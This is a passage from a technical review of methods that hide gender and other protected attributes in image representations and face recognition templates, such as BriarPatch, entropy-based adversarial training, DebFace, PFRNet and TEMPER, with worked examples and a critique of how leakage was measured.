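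The first relaxation replaces S with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen family. Gritsenko and colleagues use linear functions, which are weighted sums of the logits.

For linear functions, the maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the average logit vectors of the two groups. Write m for the men's average, f for the women's average, and w for the function's weights. The function's average value is w·m for men and w·f for women, so the difference is w·(m − f). Doubling the weights would double this difference without telling the groups apart any better, so the weights need a fixed scale, usually a length of 1 for w. The difference then equals the length of m − f times the cosine of the angle between w and m − f. It is largest when w points in the same direction as m − f, because the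 cosine is then 1 and the difference equals the length of m − f.

Suppose the "man" logit is on average 3 higher for men than for women, the "woman" logit is 4 lower, and the "athlete" logit is the same. A function that uses only the "man" logit gives a difference of 3. The best weights are 0.6, −0.8 and 0, which give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This is the distance between the means, √(3² + 4²).

The second relaxation replaces the task loss R with the squared change that the patch makes to the representation. The resulting objective is to minimize

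‖m − f‖² + λ × (average squared change in the logits)

where m and f are now the group means after patching. Nobody has to train an adversary or balance its learning speed against the patch's. The objective also needs no labels for "athlete" or any other task, because it compares the network's new output with its old one. One drawback is that, as written, the change term covers the "man" and "woman" logits too, so the objective penalizes the very changes that hide gender.

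### What the distance between means misses

If the distance between the means is zero, no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess. Later linear erasure methods make this distance zero by construction. A nonzero distance is an unreliable guide to separability, which also depends on how much the scores vary within each group.

Suppose an attacker's scores are normally distributed in each group, with the same standard deviation, and let d be the gap between the means in standard deviations. A random man's score minus a random woman's is also normally distributed. Its mean is d, and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of two independent scores add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

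| | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Gap halved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Gap and spread both halved | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |

Both changes reduce the squared distance between the means from 4 to 1, so they improve the first term of the objective equally. Halving only the gap makes gender harder to predict, but halving the spread as well leaves it as easy to predict as before, because an attacker can double every score to recover the originals.

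The change term partly protects against this. If the original means are +1 and −1, lowering every man's score by 0.5 and raising every woman's by 0.5 halves only the gap, with an average squared change of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for halving every score. The objective therefore favours the useful change if both are available. However, the same patch goes on every photograph, so it would have to push men's and women's scores in opposite directions with no information about gender beyond what is in the picture. Pulling everyone's scores towards a common value is probably easier.

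The patch pushed the output of a linear gender classifier towards zero for most photographs. Gritsenko and colleagues consider this important because it makes an attacker less certain of each person's gender. But a retrained attacker can undo a change of scale, so smaller outputs help only to the extent that the outputs for the two groups also overlap more. The overlap did increase, though the two distributions remained distinguishable.

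A nonlinear attacker can sometimes infer gender even when men's and women's scores have the same mean. If men's scores varied three times as much as women's, for example, most of the extreme scores would belong to men. Gritsenko and colleagues tested only linear attackers, which match the linear functions in their objective.

### The trade-off for "athlete"

Each experiment used only three of the 6,012 logits: "man", "woman" and one target label, such as "athlete". Gritsenko and colleagues trained and tested the patches on separate sets of OpenImages photographs. Each set had equal numbers of images labelled "man" and "woman", and no image had both labels. Training took 200 passes through the data.

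They measured separability by training a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict gender from the three logits of patched photographs and computing its AUC. They measured task performance by the AP for the target label. They trained 10 patches for each value of λ and evaluated each patch 25 times on every photograph, because the result depends on the patch's position and angle. As a baseline, they used a patch of random noise, which shows how much of the effect comes from just hiding part of the picture.

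With a large λ, the patch barely affected the attacker's AUC or the AP for "athlete". With a small λ, the AUC changed by about 0.16 and the AP fell by about 0.27. The paper reports similar results for other labels.

An AUC can't exceed 1, so after a fall of 0.16 it could still be as high as 0.84. In the example above, halving only the gap also lowers the AUC by 0.16, from 0.92 to 0.76. The loss in AP is severe. A classifier that started at 0.80 would end at 0.53. The best adversary in Wang and colleagues' experiments lowered mAP by only about 0.02, although they could retrain the whole network and measured gender leakage differently.

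The three-logit design also makes the attacker's job harder than it would be in practice. A recipient with the full list could use thousands of other labels, including clothing and sports, that were not used to train the patch. The AUC from three logits therefore underestimates what the full representation reveals.

The effect went suddenly from small to large, which Gritsenko and colleagues call a regime switch. They don't explain it, but part of the reason may be that they report λ on a logarithmic scale. In the one-dimensional example, with means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, if the patch moves every score a fraction s of the way to the midpoint, the squared gap is 4(1 − s)² and the average squared change is 2s². The objective is then lowest at s = 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.09 when λ is 20 and 0.91 when λ is 0.2. Most of the transition happens within a factor of 100 in λ, which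 looks abrupt on a scale that covers many powers of ten. A real patch can't move every score by the same fraction, and the AUC would not change at all in this model, so the model can account only for the sudden change in the gap.

### When only images labelled "woman" carry the patch

People choose whether to use a patch, so Gritsenko and colleagues also tested applying it only to photographs labelled "woman". At a λ of about 49,000 (log₁₀ λ = 4.69), the attacker separated the groups less well, while the AP for "athlete" on these photographs stayed the same. The researchers conclude that voluntary use could improve fairness with little loss of performance.

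In this setting, the patch itself becomes a clue. If only women use it, an attacker who can detect its effect on the logits knows that the person is a woman. A small λ produces a strong patch that changes the logits conspicuously, while a large λ produces one too weak to hide gender. Gritsenko and colleagues suspect that this is why an intermediate value worked best. They trained the patch for use on everyone's photographs, and suggest that one trained for voluntary use might avoid the problem. In practice, some men and only some women would probably use the patch, which would make it a weaker clue but leave many women unprotected.

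### Why the original gender logits failed and a new attacker did not

Without training a model, a recipient can subtract the "woman" logit from the "man" logit and guess "man" if the result is positive. With patched photographs, this difference had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The probabilities that Gritsenko and colleagues published for two photographs partly illustrate this result, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

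| | Photograph 1, before and after | Photograph 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "man" | 0.362, 0.002 | 0.115, 0.001 |
| Probability of "woman" | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.284, 0.008 |
| "Man" logit minus "woman" logit | 4.7, −0.9 | −1.1, −2.1 |

Before patching, the recipient would guess "man" for photograph 1 and "woman" for photograph 2, and afterwards "woman" for both. But photograph 1 still has the higher difference, so a recipient who moved the threshold from 0 to −1.5 would tell them apart again.

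Moving the decision threshold would not have changed the AUC over the whole test set, because AUC depends only on the ranking. But the difference between two logits is only one way to combine them. Suppose that, after patching, a typical man's photograph has a logit of −5 for both gender labels and a typical woman's has −6 for both. The difference is 0 for both photographs, but the sum is −10 for the man and −12 for the woman. A logistic regression trained on patched photographs can find such a combination, and can also use the "athlete" logit. Even with little or no weight on preserving the original output, no patch prevented a retrained attacker from recovering some information about gender.

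The AUC of 0.5 therefore applies to a recipient who has not noticed the patch or has not tried to adapt to it. Adapting requires only patched photographs of people whose gender is known, which the recipient can make by pasting the patch onto labelled pictures.

### How disparity on "athlete" can rise while its limit falls

Madras and colleagues argued that no classifier built on the representation can have a larger gap between the groups than the best attacker's score. Gritsenko and colleagues tested this by measuring the AUC for predicting gender from the "athlete" scores alone. An AUC closer to 0.5 means a smaller disparity. As expected, the attacker's AUC was higher than the AUC from the "athlete" scores at every λ.

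The limit fell as the patch got stronger, but the disparity on "athlete" did not always fall with it. For values of λ around 10,000, the disparity could be larger than without a patch. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the disparity may start far below the limit and so can rise even as the limit falls. The relaxed objective also allows this increase, since it sums the squared gaps on all three logits. A patch can score well by greatly reducing the gaps on "man" and "woman" while increasing the gap on "athlete", as in this invented example, where the logits are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

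| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on "man" (men minus women) | 4 | 1 |
| Gap on "woman" | −4 | −1 |
| Gap on "athlete" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared distance between the means | 32.25 | 3 |
| AUC of the best attacker | above 0.99 | 0.89 |
| AUC for gender from "athlete" alone | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The objective improves by a factor of more than ten, and the attacker does worse. But a company that uses only the "athlete" score would treat men and women more differently than before.

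With a very small λ, the disparity on "athlete" did fall below its original level, and the AUC approached 0.5. The AP for "athlete" also fell most at this setting, so the scores seem to have become more equal partly by becoming less informative. Someone who cares about one particular decision should therefore measure its disparity directly. The attacker's AUC is more useful when nobody knows how the recipient will use the representation.

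### User-side image changes in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods spread small changes over the whole photograph or generate a new one. Many target vision-language models. These models answer questions about images in words, so anyone can ask for a person's gender without training a classifier.

Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) also use a difference between averages in *PrivMark*. They collected pairs of responses that differ only in whether they disclose personal details, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity to get a direction in which to push it. They adjusted the photograph in 100 steps to move the model's activity in that direction, changing no pixel value by more than about 10% of its full range. They computed one change to keep personal details out of general descriptions and another to make the model refuse direct questions. The table shows the results for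 gender, with accuracy on unrelated questions measured on images with the first change.

| Model | Gender words removed from descriptions | Refusals to state gender, before and after | Accuracy on unrelated questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.3% | 0.0%, 52.1% | 62.3%, 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.8% | 7.5%, 44.3% | 63.1%, 50.0% |
| InternVL3 | 80.2% | 8.4%, 61.0% | 60.6%, 45.5% |

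Gender was generally harder to suppress than race or weight, because English descriptions of people almost always need a word such as "she" or "man". The effect also depended on the model. Changes computed on LLaVA-1.5 reduced mentions of all five personal attributes by 20.3% on GPT-4o, compared with 13.2% for random noise of the same strength. Strong JPEG compression, which any recipient can apply, cut the suppression on LLaVA-1.5 from 59.8% to 29.4%. Xing and colleagues leave open how well the method would work against an attacker who optimizes against it, and warn against presenting it to users as a privacy guarantee.

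Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, adjust a photograph so that a model refuses private questions but still answers ordinary ones. On the model InstructBLIP, the adjustment cut the share of private questions answered from 93.55% to 13.55%, and the share of ordinary questions answered only from 96.97% to 94.68%. The model answered 31.57% of private questions that had not been used to compute the adjustment. The questions about sex used photographs with nobody in them, so a model had to guess the owner's sex from objects and style. The protection barely carried over to other models.

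A refusal is weak evidence of removal, because the model may still represent gender internally and a different classifier could infer it from the same pixels. For example, *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports a method that lowers models' performance at inferring sex, income and three other attributes by an average of 45% but still allows the original photograph to be restored at high quality. The altered photograph, together with whatever the restoration requires, must therefore still contain the information about those attributes.

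In *CLOAK*, Yang and Ardakanian (2025) go further and generate a new face photograph. They use a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, and steer it towards the user's identity and away from the user's gender. A gender classifier's accuracy fell from 99.86% to about 50%, while another classifier's accuracy at recognizing the user's ID fell only from 99.00% to 96.61%. However, they had trained the gender classifier on the original photographs. Like the recipient who relied on Inception's original gender logits, it is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained attacker would perform. Moreover, wherever an ID belongs to a single person, an attacker who recognizes the ID and knows that person's gender doesn't need a gender classifier.

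*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of retrained attackers on photographs. The attacker runs labelled photographs through the protection method and trains a new classifier on the results. The test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and covered six methods that use adversarial training to alter the data. Gender accuracy was 98.9% on unprotected photographs, and always guessing the larger group would have given 59.4%. Against the six methods, the retrained attackers' accuracy was between 92.2% and 98.8%. Even the method with the lowest figure gave little privacy, and it also reduced accuracy at recognizing a smile from 92.9% to 82.8%.

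Chen and colleagues compared these six methods with their own, and several of the six left the other attributes almost as easy to recognize as before. Settings that favoured removal more strongly might have hidden more. Still, their experiments on motion-sensor data suggest that the methods' designers made a common mistake, taking the training adversary's failure as evidence that the attribute had been removed. With one method, the training adversary predicted gender with 57.0% accuracy, the same as guessing, while a new attacker reached 83.3%.

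Protected face recognition templates can leak information in a similar way. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes how to regenerate faces from them, and the regenerated faces still show gender, age and skin colour.

Chen and colleagues' own method does much better against a retrained attacker, which identified gender with 61.3% accuracy, only 1.9 points above guessing. The method replaces each photograph with one drawn at random from a set of 4,096 others. Training adjusts the probabilities of the draw so that the replacement reveals little about the original person's gender but usually matches on chosen attributes, such as smiling. Accuracy at recognizing a smile was almost unchanged at 92.2%, but accuracy for a slightly open mouth, which training had not specifically preserved, fell from 94.0% to 79.9%. Random replacement can destroy information that a fixed transformation would only disguise.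 However, the recipient gets a picture of somebody else, which may be acceptable for a service that counts smiles but is useless to a person who wants to share their own photograph.

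## Training for uncertainty instead of error: CIFAR, lit faces and face recognition

The standard objective rewards the encoder for making the training adversary as wrong as possible, but reliably wrong answers still reveal the protected attribute. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) proposed making the adversary uncertain instead. In their image tests, the encoder hides an object's class or the direction of the light, which stand in for a protected attribute. Face recognition systems later used similar objectives to hide gender, which is harder because a person's identity determines their gender.

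### How a wrong answer can be informative

Roy and Boddeti give an example with three classes, the first of which is correct. The adversary outputs either probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 or a third for each class. The standard objective depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it rates the two outputs as equally good. But the first output favours the third class over the second, which the uniform output does not. Entropy distinguishes them because it is the sum of −p log p over all the classes. It is 1.01 for the first output and 1.10, the maximum for three classes, for the uniform one.

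In a more extreme case, the adversary gives the correct class 0.01 and one wrong class 0.98, so its loss is 4.6, compared with 1.1 for the uniform answer. This outcome scores better under the standard objective, even though an attacker with a few labelled cases could learn which class the confident mistake stands for.

The entropy version changes only the encoder's aim. With T again the task classifier's loss, H the average entropy of the adversary's answers and m the number of classes, the encoder now minimizes:

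T + λ(log m − H)

The term in brackets is zero when every prediction is uniform, and a larger λ gives removal more weight. The encoder's removal term no longer requires the true protected attribute, so the encoder can also learn from images without that label, but the adversary still needs some labelled images.

With a perfect adversary, training for uncertainty instead of error would not change the objective's value. Suppose the adversary predicts "70% class 1, 30% class 2" for a set of images, and exactly 70% of them belong to class 1. Its average loss on those images is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, which is also the entropy of its prediction. The two objectives differ only because real adversaries lag behind the encoder during training.

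High entropy doesn't guarantee that the protected attribute has been removed. An adversary that outputs "51% man" for every man and "49% man" for every woman has almost maximal entropy, yet its AUC is 1. The encoder can produce such outputs by squeezing all the vectors together, much as a BriarPatch could shrink the logits without mixing the groups. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by rescaling each coordinate to a standard spread before passing it to the adversary.

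### A game with three numbers

Roy and Boddeti also argue that the standard game may never converge, and illustrate this with a very small model. The encoder multiplies its input by w₁. The adversary and the task classifier multiply the result by w₂ and w₃, and each turns its product into a probability. All four examples have the input 1, and their labels cover the four combinations of two yes-or-no labels, so neither classifier can do better than chance. At w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = 0, both output 50%.

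The researchers followed the players' simultaneous gradient steps near this point. With w₃ fixed at zero, the encoder and the adversary circled the point under the standard objective and converged to it under the entropy objective.

A single step shows why. Suppose w₁, w₂ and λ are all 1, and the encoder and adversary each take a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The adversary predicts 73%, so it lowers w₂ to 0.977 to bring its prediction closer to 50%. Under the standard objective, the encoder increases w₁ to 1.023 to raise the adversary's loss, and the pair's distance from the origin stays at 1.41. Under the entropy objective, the encoder instead lowers w₁ to 0.980, also to bring the prediction closer to 50%, and the distance falls to 1.38.

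The model proves that the standard game can fail to reach its equilibrium even when there is no protected information to hide, but it can't show how often this happens in networks with millions of weights. Both objectives converged with a different adversary, one that squares its input and adds a constant. Failing to reach the origin also doesn't necessarily mean that the representation leaks protected information, because when w₂ is zero the adversary outputs 50% whatever w₁ is.

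### Faces under five lights

For the image tests, Roy and Boddeti froze the trained encoder and trained a new attacker on its output. Extended Yale B contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The task was to recognize the person while hiding the direction of the light. They trained on 190 photographs, one for each person in each lighting direction, and tested on 1,096.

| Method | Lighting recognized | Person recognized |
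|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no removal | 96% | 78% |
| Standard objective | 57% | 89% |
| Entropy objective | 40% | 89% |

The entropy objective hid the lighting better without reducing identity accuracy. But attackers still did much better than the 20% expected from guessing among five directions, so much of the lighting information remained. Identifying people doesn't require this information, because each person appears under every light. The figure for the standard objective comes from earlier work, so part of the difference may be due to the attackers rather than the encoders.

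A small synthetic experiment compared the two objectives using points in a plane instead of images. The attacker's accuracy was 63% with the entropy objective and 70% with the standard one.

### The trade-off on CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the task was to tell living things from objects while hiding the class, such as "dog" or "ship". On CIFAR-100, the task was to predict one of 20 superclasses, such as "fish", while hiding which of the superclass's five classes the image showed. Roy and Boddeti used ResNet-18 as the encoder and varied the trade-off weight. They repeated each experiment five times and formed a trade-off front from the results for which no other result had both higher task accuracy and lower attacker accuracy.

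They summarized each front by its hypervolume, the area of all the outcomes that are worse than at least one point on the front. A result with 90% task accuracy and 20% attacker accuracy covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding a result at 60% and 10% covers a further 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, for a total of 0.78. A larger hypervolume is better, and the entropy objective had the largest on both collections. A drawback is that the measure counts parts of the front that nobody would use.

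The individual results are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, at about 97.5% task accuracy, the attacker identified the class 20.83% of the time with the standard objective and 21.17% with the entropy objective. The entropy objective did better only at lower task accuracy, where the attacker succeeded 12.00% of the time at 92.34% task accuracy, compared with 14.27% at 91.15% for the standard objective.

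Those figures are implausibly low as measures of removal, because the task label narrows down the class. An attacker on CIFAR-100 can run the task classifier and pick at random one of the five classes in the predicted superclass. With a task accuracy of 70%, this attacker is right 70/5 = 14% of the time. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each result.

| CIFAR-100 objective | Task accuracy | Fresh attacker | Guess within predicted superclass |
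|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71.99% | 30.69% | 14.4% |
| Standard | 70.52% | 15.09% | 14.1% |
| Entropy | 70.50% | 16.43% | 14.1% |
| Entropy | 67.63% | 13.23% | 13.5% |
| Entropy | 63.81% | 8.38% | 12.8% |
| Entropy | 59.11% | 2.81% | 11.8% |

Near 70% task accuracy, both objectives removed most of what the attacker could learn beyond the superclass, and the standard objective did slightly better. In the last three rows, the trained attacker did worse than the simple guess, so it missed information that the representation contained. The same is true on CIFAR-10 at 92.34% task accuracy, where the trained attacker was right 12% of the time but a guess based on the task classifier would be right at least 18% of the time.

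Roy and Boddeti conclude that the entropy objective is far better on CIFAR-100, but its advantage comes mainly from these failed attackers. Keeping only the best results of repeated runs makes the problem worse, since a run in which the attacker trains badly looks like a success. The encoder may also have placed its vectors very close together, which can make a new classifier hard to train. Öztürk and colleagues saw this on faces, where a deep attacker given tightly concentrated vectors without rescaling put every image into the larger gender group.

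### Focal entropy

Making the adversary's predictions uniform over all 100 classes conflicts with the CIFAR-100 task, which requires the representation to reveal the superclass. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) eases this conflict by dividing the classes to be hidden into a few similar ones and many dissimilar ones for each image, using either the labels or a model's scores. The encoder then tries to make the adversary's predictions uniform within each group. Klein and Nabi call this focal entropy because it concentrates on the classes that are easiest to confuse.

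The CIFAR-100 experiments used five similar classes, the same number as in each superclass. An adversary can therefore be unable to tell whether an image shows a shark or a trout and still identify it as a fish. The paper's text divides probability equally between the similar classes and all the others, which would give each similar class 10%, but its formula gives the five similar classes 95% in total, or 19% each. A faster version maximizes entropy separately within each group and does not specify how to divide probability between them.

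The encoder also divides its output into two vectors, a target part and a residual part. A classifier predicts the task label from the target part, while an adversary tries to predict the hidden label from it. The labels are swapped for the residual part, where a classifier learns to predict the hidden label and another adversary tries to predict the task label. This lets the encoder put the private information in the residual part. After training, the owner discards that part and shares only the target part.

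| Data and method | Task accuracy | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary entropy | 70% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, focal entropy | 82% | 16% |
| CelebA, no adversary | 91% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, ordinary entropy | 90% | 6.1% |
| CelebA, focal entropy | 90% | below 1% |

On CIFAR-100, a random guess among the five classes in the predicted superclass would be right 82/5 = 16.4% of the time, so the attacker learned essentially nothing beyond the task label. On CelebA, the task was to predict 40 attributes, such as smiling, while hiding which of 10,177 people the photograph showed. An attacker with about twice the capacity of the training adversary raised identification accuracy only from 0.7% to 0.9%, though a much stronger attacker might find more.

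Klein and Nabi's comparison with ordinary entropy is better evidence than their comparison with other methods, because they copied the other methods' figures from earlier papers, some of them incorrectly. They list the entropy objective's lighting accuracy on Yale B as 57%, while Roy and Boddeti reported 40%. Their CIFAR-100 row for the standard objective, with 74% task accuracy and 80% attacker accuracy, repeats the figures from a table about German credit records. Roy and Boddeti found attacker accuracy of about 15% at 70% task accuracy. The networks also differ, since Roy and Boddeti's reached only 71.99% on the CIFAR-100 task without removal.

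On Yale B, focal entropy reduced the accuracy of predicting lighting to 20%, the same as guessing, and recognized 90% of the people. In the copied figures, one older method did as well on lighting and recognized 86% of the people. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) had solved a restricted version of the game exactly, avoiding alternating training and its convergence problems.

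In the CelebA experiment, removing identity information reduced accuracy most for attributes closely tied to identity, including gender, and little for expressions. Face recognition has the reverse problem, since it must keep identity while removing attributes such as gender.

### Why a face template can't be independent of gender

A face recognition system stores a vector, called a template, for each enrolled person and compares new photographs with these templates. Anyone who obtains the templates can try to predict gender from them. The system's owner wants templates that identify people without revealing gender.

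Strictly speaking, a template can't identify a person with certainty and also be independent of gender. Öztürk and colleagues argue this from entropy. Each person in the data has one recorded gender, so a template that identifies the person with certainty leaves no uncertainty about the recorded gender. Independence would require as much uncertainty about gender with the template as without it, which is possible here only if everyone has the same gender.

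An attacker who already has a labelled template of someone can recognize that person and look up their gender, and no removal method can prevent this while recognition works. But a method might still stop the attacker from predicting the gender of people outside its labelled set. If the system gave every person a random code, for example, the codes of known people would reveal nothing about anyone else. A real system can't do this, because it must recognize people who were not in its training data, using visible features that also differ between men and women. The practical question is how much recognition accuracy the owner must give up to hide the gender of people the attacker doesn't know.

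### DebFace

*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) presents DebFace, a network intended to make errors vary less between groups, with privacy as a further benefit. DebFace computes four vectors from a photograph, for identity, gender, age and race. Each vector has its own classifier, which also acts as an adversary on other vectors. For example, the gender classifier is trained on the gender vector, while the encoder learns to make that classifier's output uniform when it is applied to the identity vector.

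The loss is the average of −log p over the classes. Like the entropy objective, it pushes the adversary's prediction towards uniform, but it pushes harder when the adversary is confident. If the adversary's probability for one gender rises from 99% to 99.99%, this loss rises from 2.3 to 4.6, while log m − H rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. The entropy objective therefore gives the encoder little training signal when the adversary is very confident.

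Another classifier learns to distinguish the four vectors of one photograph from a mixture of vectors from different photographs. The encoder learns to make this classifier fail, which makes the vectors less dependent on each other. Gong and colleagues had no demographic labels for their main training set, so they used labels predicted by other networks.

They then trained a two-layer network to predict each attribute from the identity vector. The table also covers DemoID, a version that recombines the identity vector with the gender and race vectors. In verification, the system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts.

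| | Ordinary network | DebFace identity vector | DemoID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender predicted | 95.27% | 73.36% | not tested |
| Race predicted | 89.82% | 61.79% | not tested |
| Age group predicted | 78.14% | 49.91% | not tested |
| Verification accuracy on LFW | 99.38% | 98.97% | 99.50% |
| True match rate on IJB-C, false match rate 0.1% | 92.9% | 89.5% | 92.9% |

DebFace removed much of the information about gender, but an attacker could still identify it correctly almost three times in four. The loss in recognition performance looks negligible on LFW, an older collection on which most systems score nearly 100%. On the harder IJB-C, the loss was 3.4 points at a false match rate of 0.1%, although DebFace did slightly better than the ordinary network at stricter settings.

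Gender helps a network tell people apart. Without gender and other demographic cues, a larger share of DebFace's false matches involved people from different demographic groups. Verification became more even across up to 48 groups defined by gender, race and age, with the standard deviation of the AUC falling from 6.83 to 5.07 points. This was partly because performance worsened on the groups with the most images. An owner who cares more about accuracy can use DemoID, but its template includes gender and race by design.

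### PFRNet and its retests

PFRNet, from 2020, works on existing templates and uses no adversary. In *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues trained a network to split a 512-number face embedding into 496 numbers for identity and 16 for gender. A decoder must rebuild the original embedding from the two parts together. For each coordinate in the identity part, training pulls the average value for men and the average for women together, and does the same for the averages of the squared values. In the gender part, it pushes these averages apart. The owner keeps only the identity part.

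Like the BriarPatch's distance between means, this objective is relaxed, though including the squares makes it stricter. It still ignores relationships between coordinates. If two coordinates always have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, men and women can match on every average and every average square, but the sign of the two coordinates' product still reveals gender.

| Data set | Gender errors, before and after | Equal error rate, before and after |
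|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.8%, 43.5% | 5.9%, 8.6% |
| LFW | 4.9%, 41.4% | 1.8%, 2.8% |
| Adience | 14.5%, 50.2% | 5.6%, 6.4% |

The equal error rate is the rate of false matches at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. The attacker was a logistic regression, and a linear attacker can recover little once the group averages match. PFRNet was therefore almost bound to appear to remove nearly all of the attribute information in this test. The loss in recognition performance seems modest.

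Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, obtained the templates from PFRNet's designers and tried two other kinds of attack. The first uses nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, most of which can use nonlinear patterns. The second compares a protected template with protected templates of people whose gender the attacker knows, and infers gender from the closest matches. This works because two different people whom a recognition system scores as similar are usually of the same gender. Any method that preserves similarity scores is likely to preserve this pattern too. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of attack when trained on one collection and tested on another.

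| Attacker's data, target | Classifier, original templates | Classifier, PFRNet | Closest matches, PFRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, Adience | 91.00% | 79.70% | 83.67% |
| Adience, CelebA | 94.54% | 63.16% | 82.15% |
| Adience, LFW | 96.93% | 76.39% | 79.97% |
| CelebA, Adience | 91.42% | 86.00% | 72.89% |

The last row contradicts the original result most directly. In the original result, a logistic regression trained on CelebA was right about half the time on Adience, but a support vector machine trained and tested on the same datasets was right 86% of the time. Neither kind of attack was always stronger, and on CelebA, relying on the best ordinary classifier would have understated the leakage from the representation by 19 points.

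Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt PFRNet for embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, and got even worse results. Every setting that brought gender prediction accuracy below 92% also reduced the true match rate to under 0.1% at a false match rate of 0.1%. Their rebuilt version may partly explain this. Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested the designers' own templates on LFW, an easier dataset, and found that PFRNet rejected only 7.1% of same-person pairs at the same false match rate.

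### Entropy training on face templates in 2026

TEMPER returns to the entropy objective. It leaves the recognition network unchanged and learns a linear map that shortens each 512-number embedding. The map starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Training then adjusts the map to push an adversary's gender predictions towards equal probabilities. Another loss term keeps the similarity between two photographs of the same person close to its original value, which stops the map from giving everyone the same shortened embedding.

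Öztürk and colleagues tested each method with newly trained attackers from four families and reported the accuracy of the most successful one on people who were not in its training data. They averaged accuracy over men and women, so guessing scores 50%. The true match rates were measured on IJB-C at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Templates | Strongest attacker on gender | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
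| Original | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| PCA only, 22 numbers | 58.4% | 82.3% |
| TEMPER, moderate removal | 57.0% | 94.2% |
| Best earlier method, near chance | at most 52.5% | 76.7% |
| TEMPER, near chance | at most 52.5% | 82.4% |

Reducing gender accuracy to near chance raised the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects from 2.4% to 17.6%. Stopping at 57% gender accuracy kept rejections to 5.8%. Removing gender information therefore makes identity harder to recognize, and most of the increase in rejections comes from the last few points of removal.

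Shortening the template to 22 numbers with PCA, which needs no gender labels, accounted for over 80% of the fall in the attacker's gender accuracy at that length. Adversarial training accounted for the rest. With 256 numbers, TEMPER barely reduced gender accuracy. Shorter vectors may also explain part of the success of other removal methods, so a fair test should compare those methods with simple shortening.

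In one variant, the training adversary's accuracy again understated how much gender information an attacker could recover. The method trained its adversary on templates with random noise added but released the templates without the noise. The training adversary's accuracy on gender was at most 51.8%, while a fresh attacker's was at least 62.2%.

TEMPER's results for ethnicity are weaker. With four groups, guessing is right 25% of the time, and attackers trained on a separate face collection came close to that at a true match rate of 79.6%. When attackers could train on other people from the test collection, they beat guessing by more than 2.5 points on every version tested. Their accuracy was 28.7% and 30.0% on the two best versions, and on one version with weaker removal it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. For gender, attackers stayed near chance on one of two settings in the same test. An owner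 should therefore assume that the attacker has labelled templates from a similar population.

Removal made false matches more even between men and women, but it increased false rejections for both. With moderate removal, the system wrongly rejected 7.8% of women's same-person pairs and 4.5% of men's.

The conflict also appears outside face recognition, but how strong it is depends on the signal. According to *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026), demographic information in voice embeddings lies in directions that can be removed while keeping the directions that identify the speaker. In embeddings of typing behaviour, the same timing and pressure signals carry both demographics and identity, so hiding demographics makes users harder to recognize.

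When the owner only needs to compare face templates, encryption avoids the choice between privacy and accuracy. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) tested several protections, including compressed embeddings and added noise, and found that gender, age and ethnicity leaked from all of them except encrypted embeddings. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare templates without decrypting them, and recognition accuracy hardly changed. It does not protect against a recipient who holds the key or needs the vectors themselves, such as a hospital that trains a model on shared embeddings.

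## Adversarial removal compared with other fairness methods: CIFAR-10S, CelebA and chest X-rays

Someone who keeps the representation private and only wants fair predictions doesn't have to remove the protected attribute. They could instead rebalance the training data or give each group its own classifier. Two large comparisons tested whether removal works better, and their results seem to conflict. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training made an object classifier worse than no debiasing. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that it produced the fairest chest X-ray models at new hospitals.

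### CIFAR-10S and its planted bias

CIFAR-10S is a skewed version of CIFAR-10 in which colour stands in for the protected attribute. Five classes each have 4,750 training images in colour and 250 in greyscale, and the other five have the reverse. Each test image appears twice, once in colour and once in greyscale.

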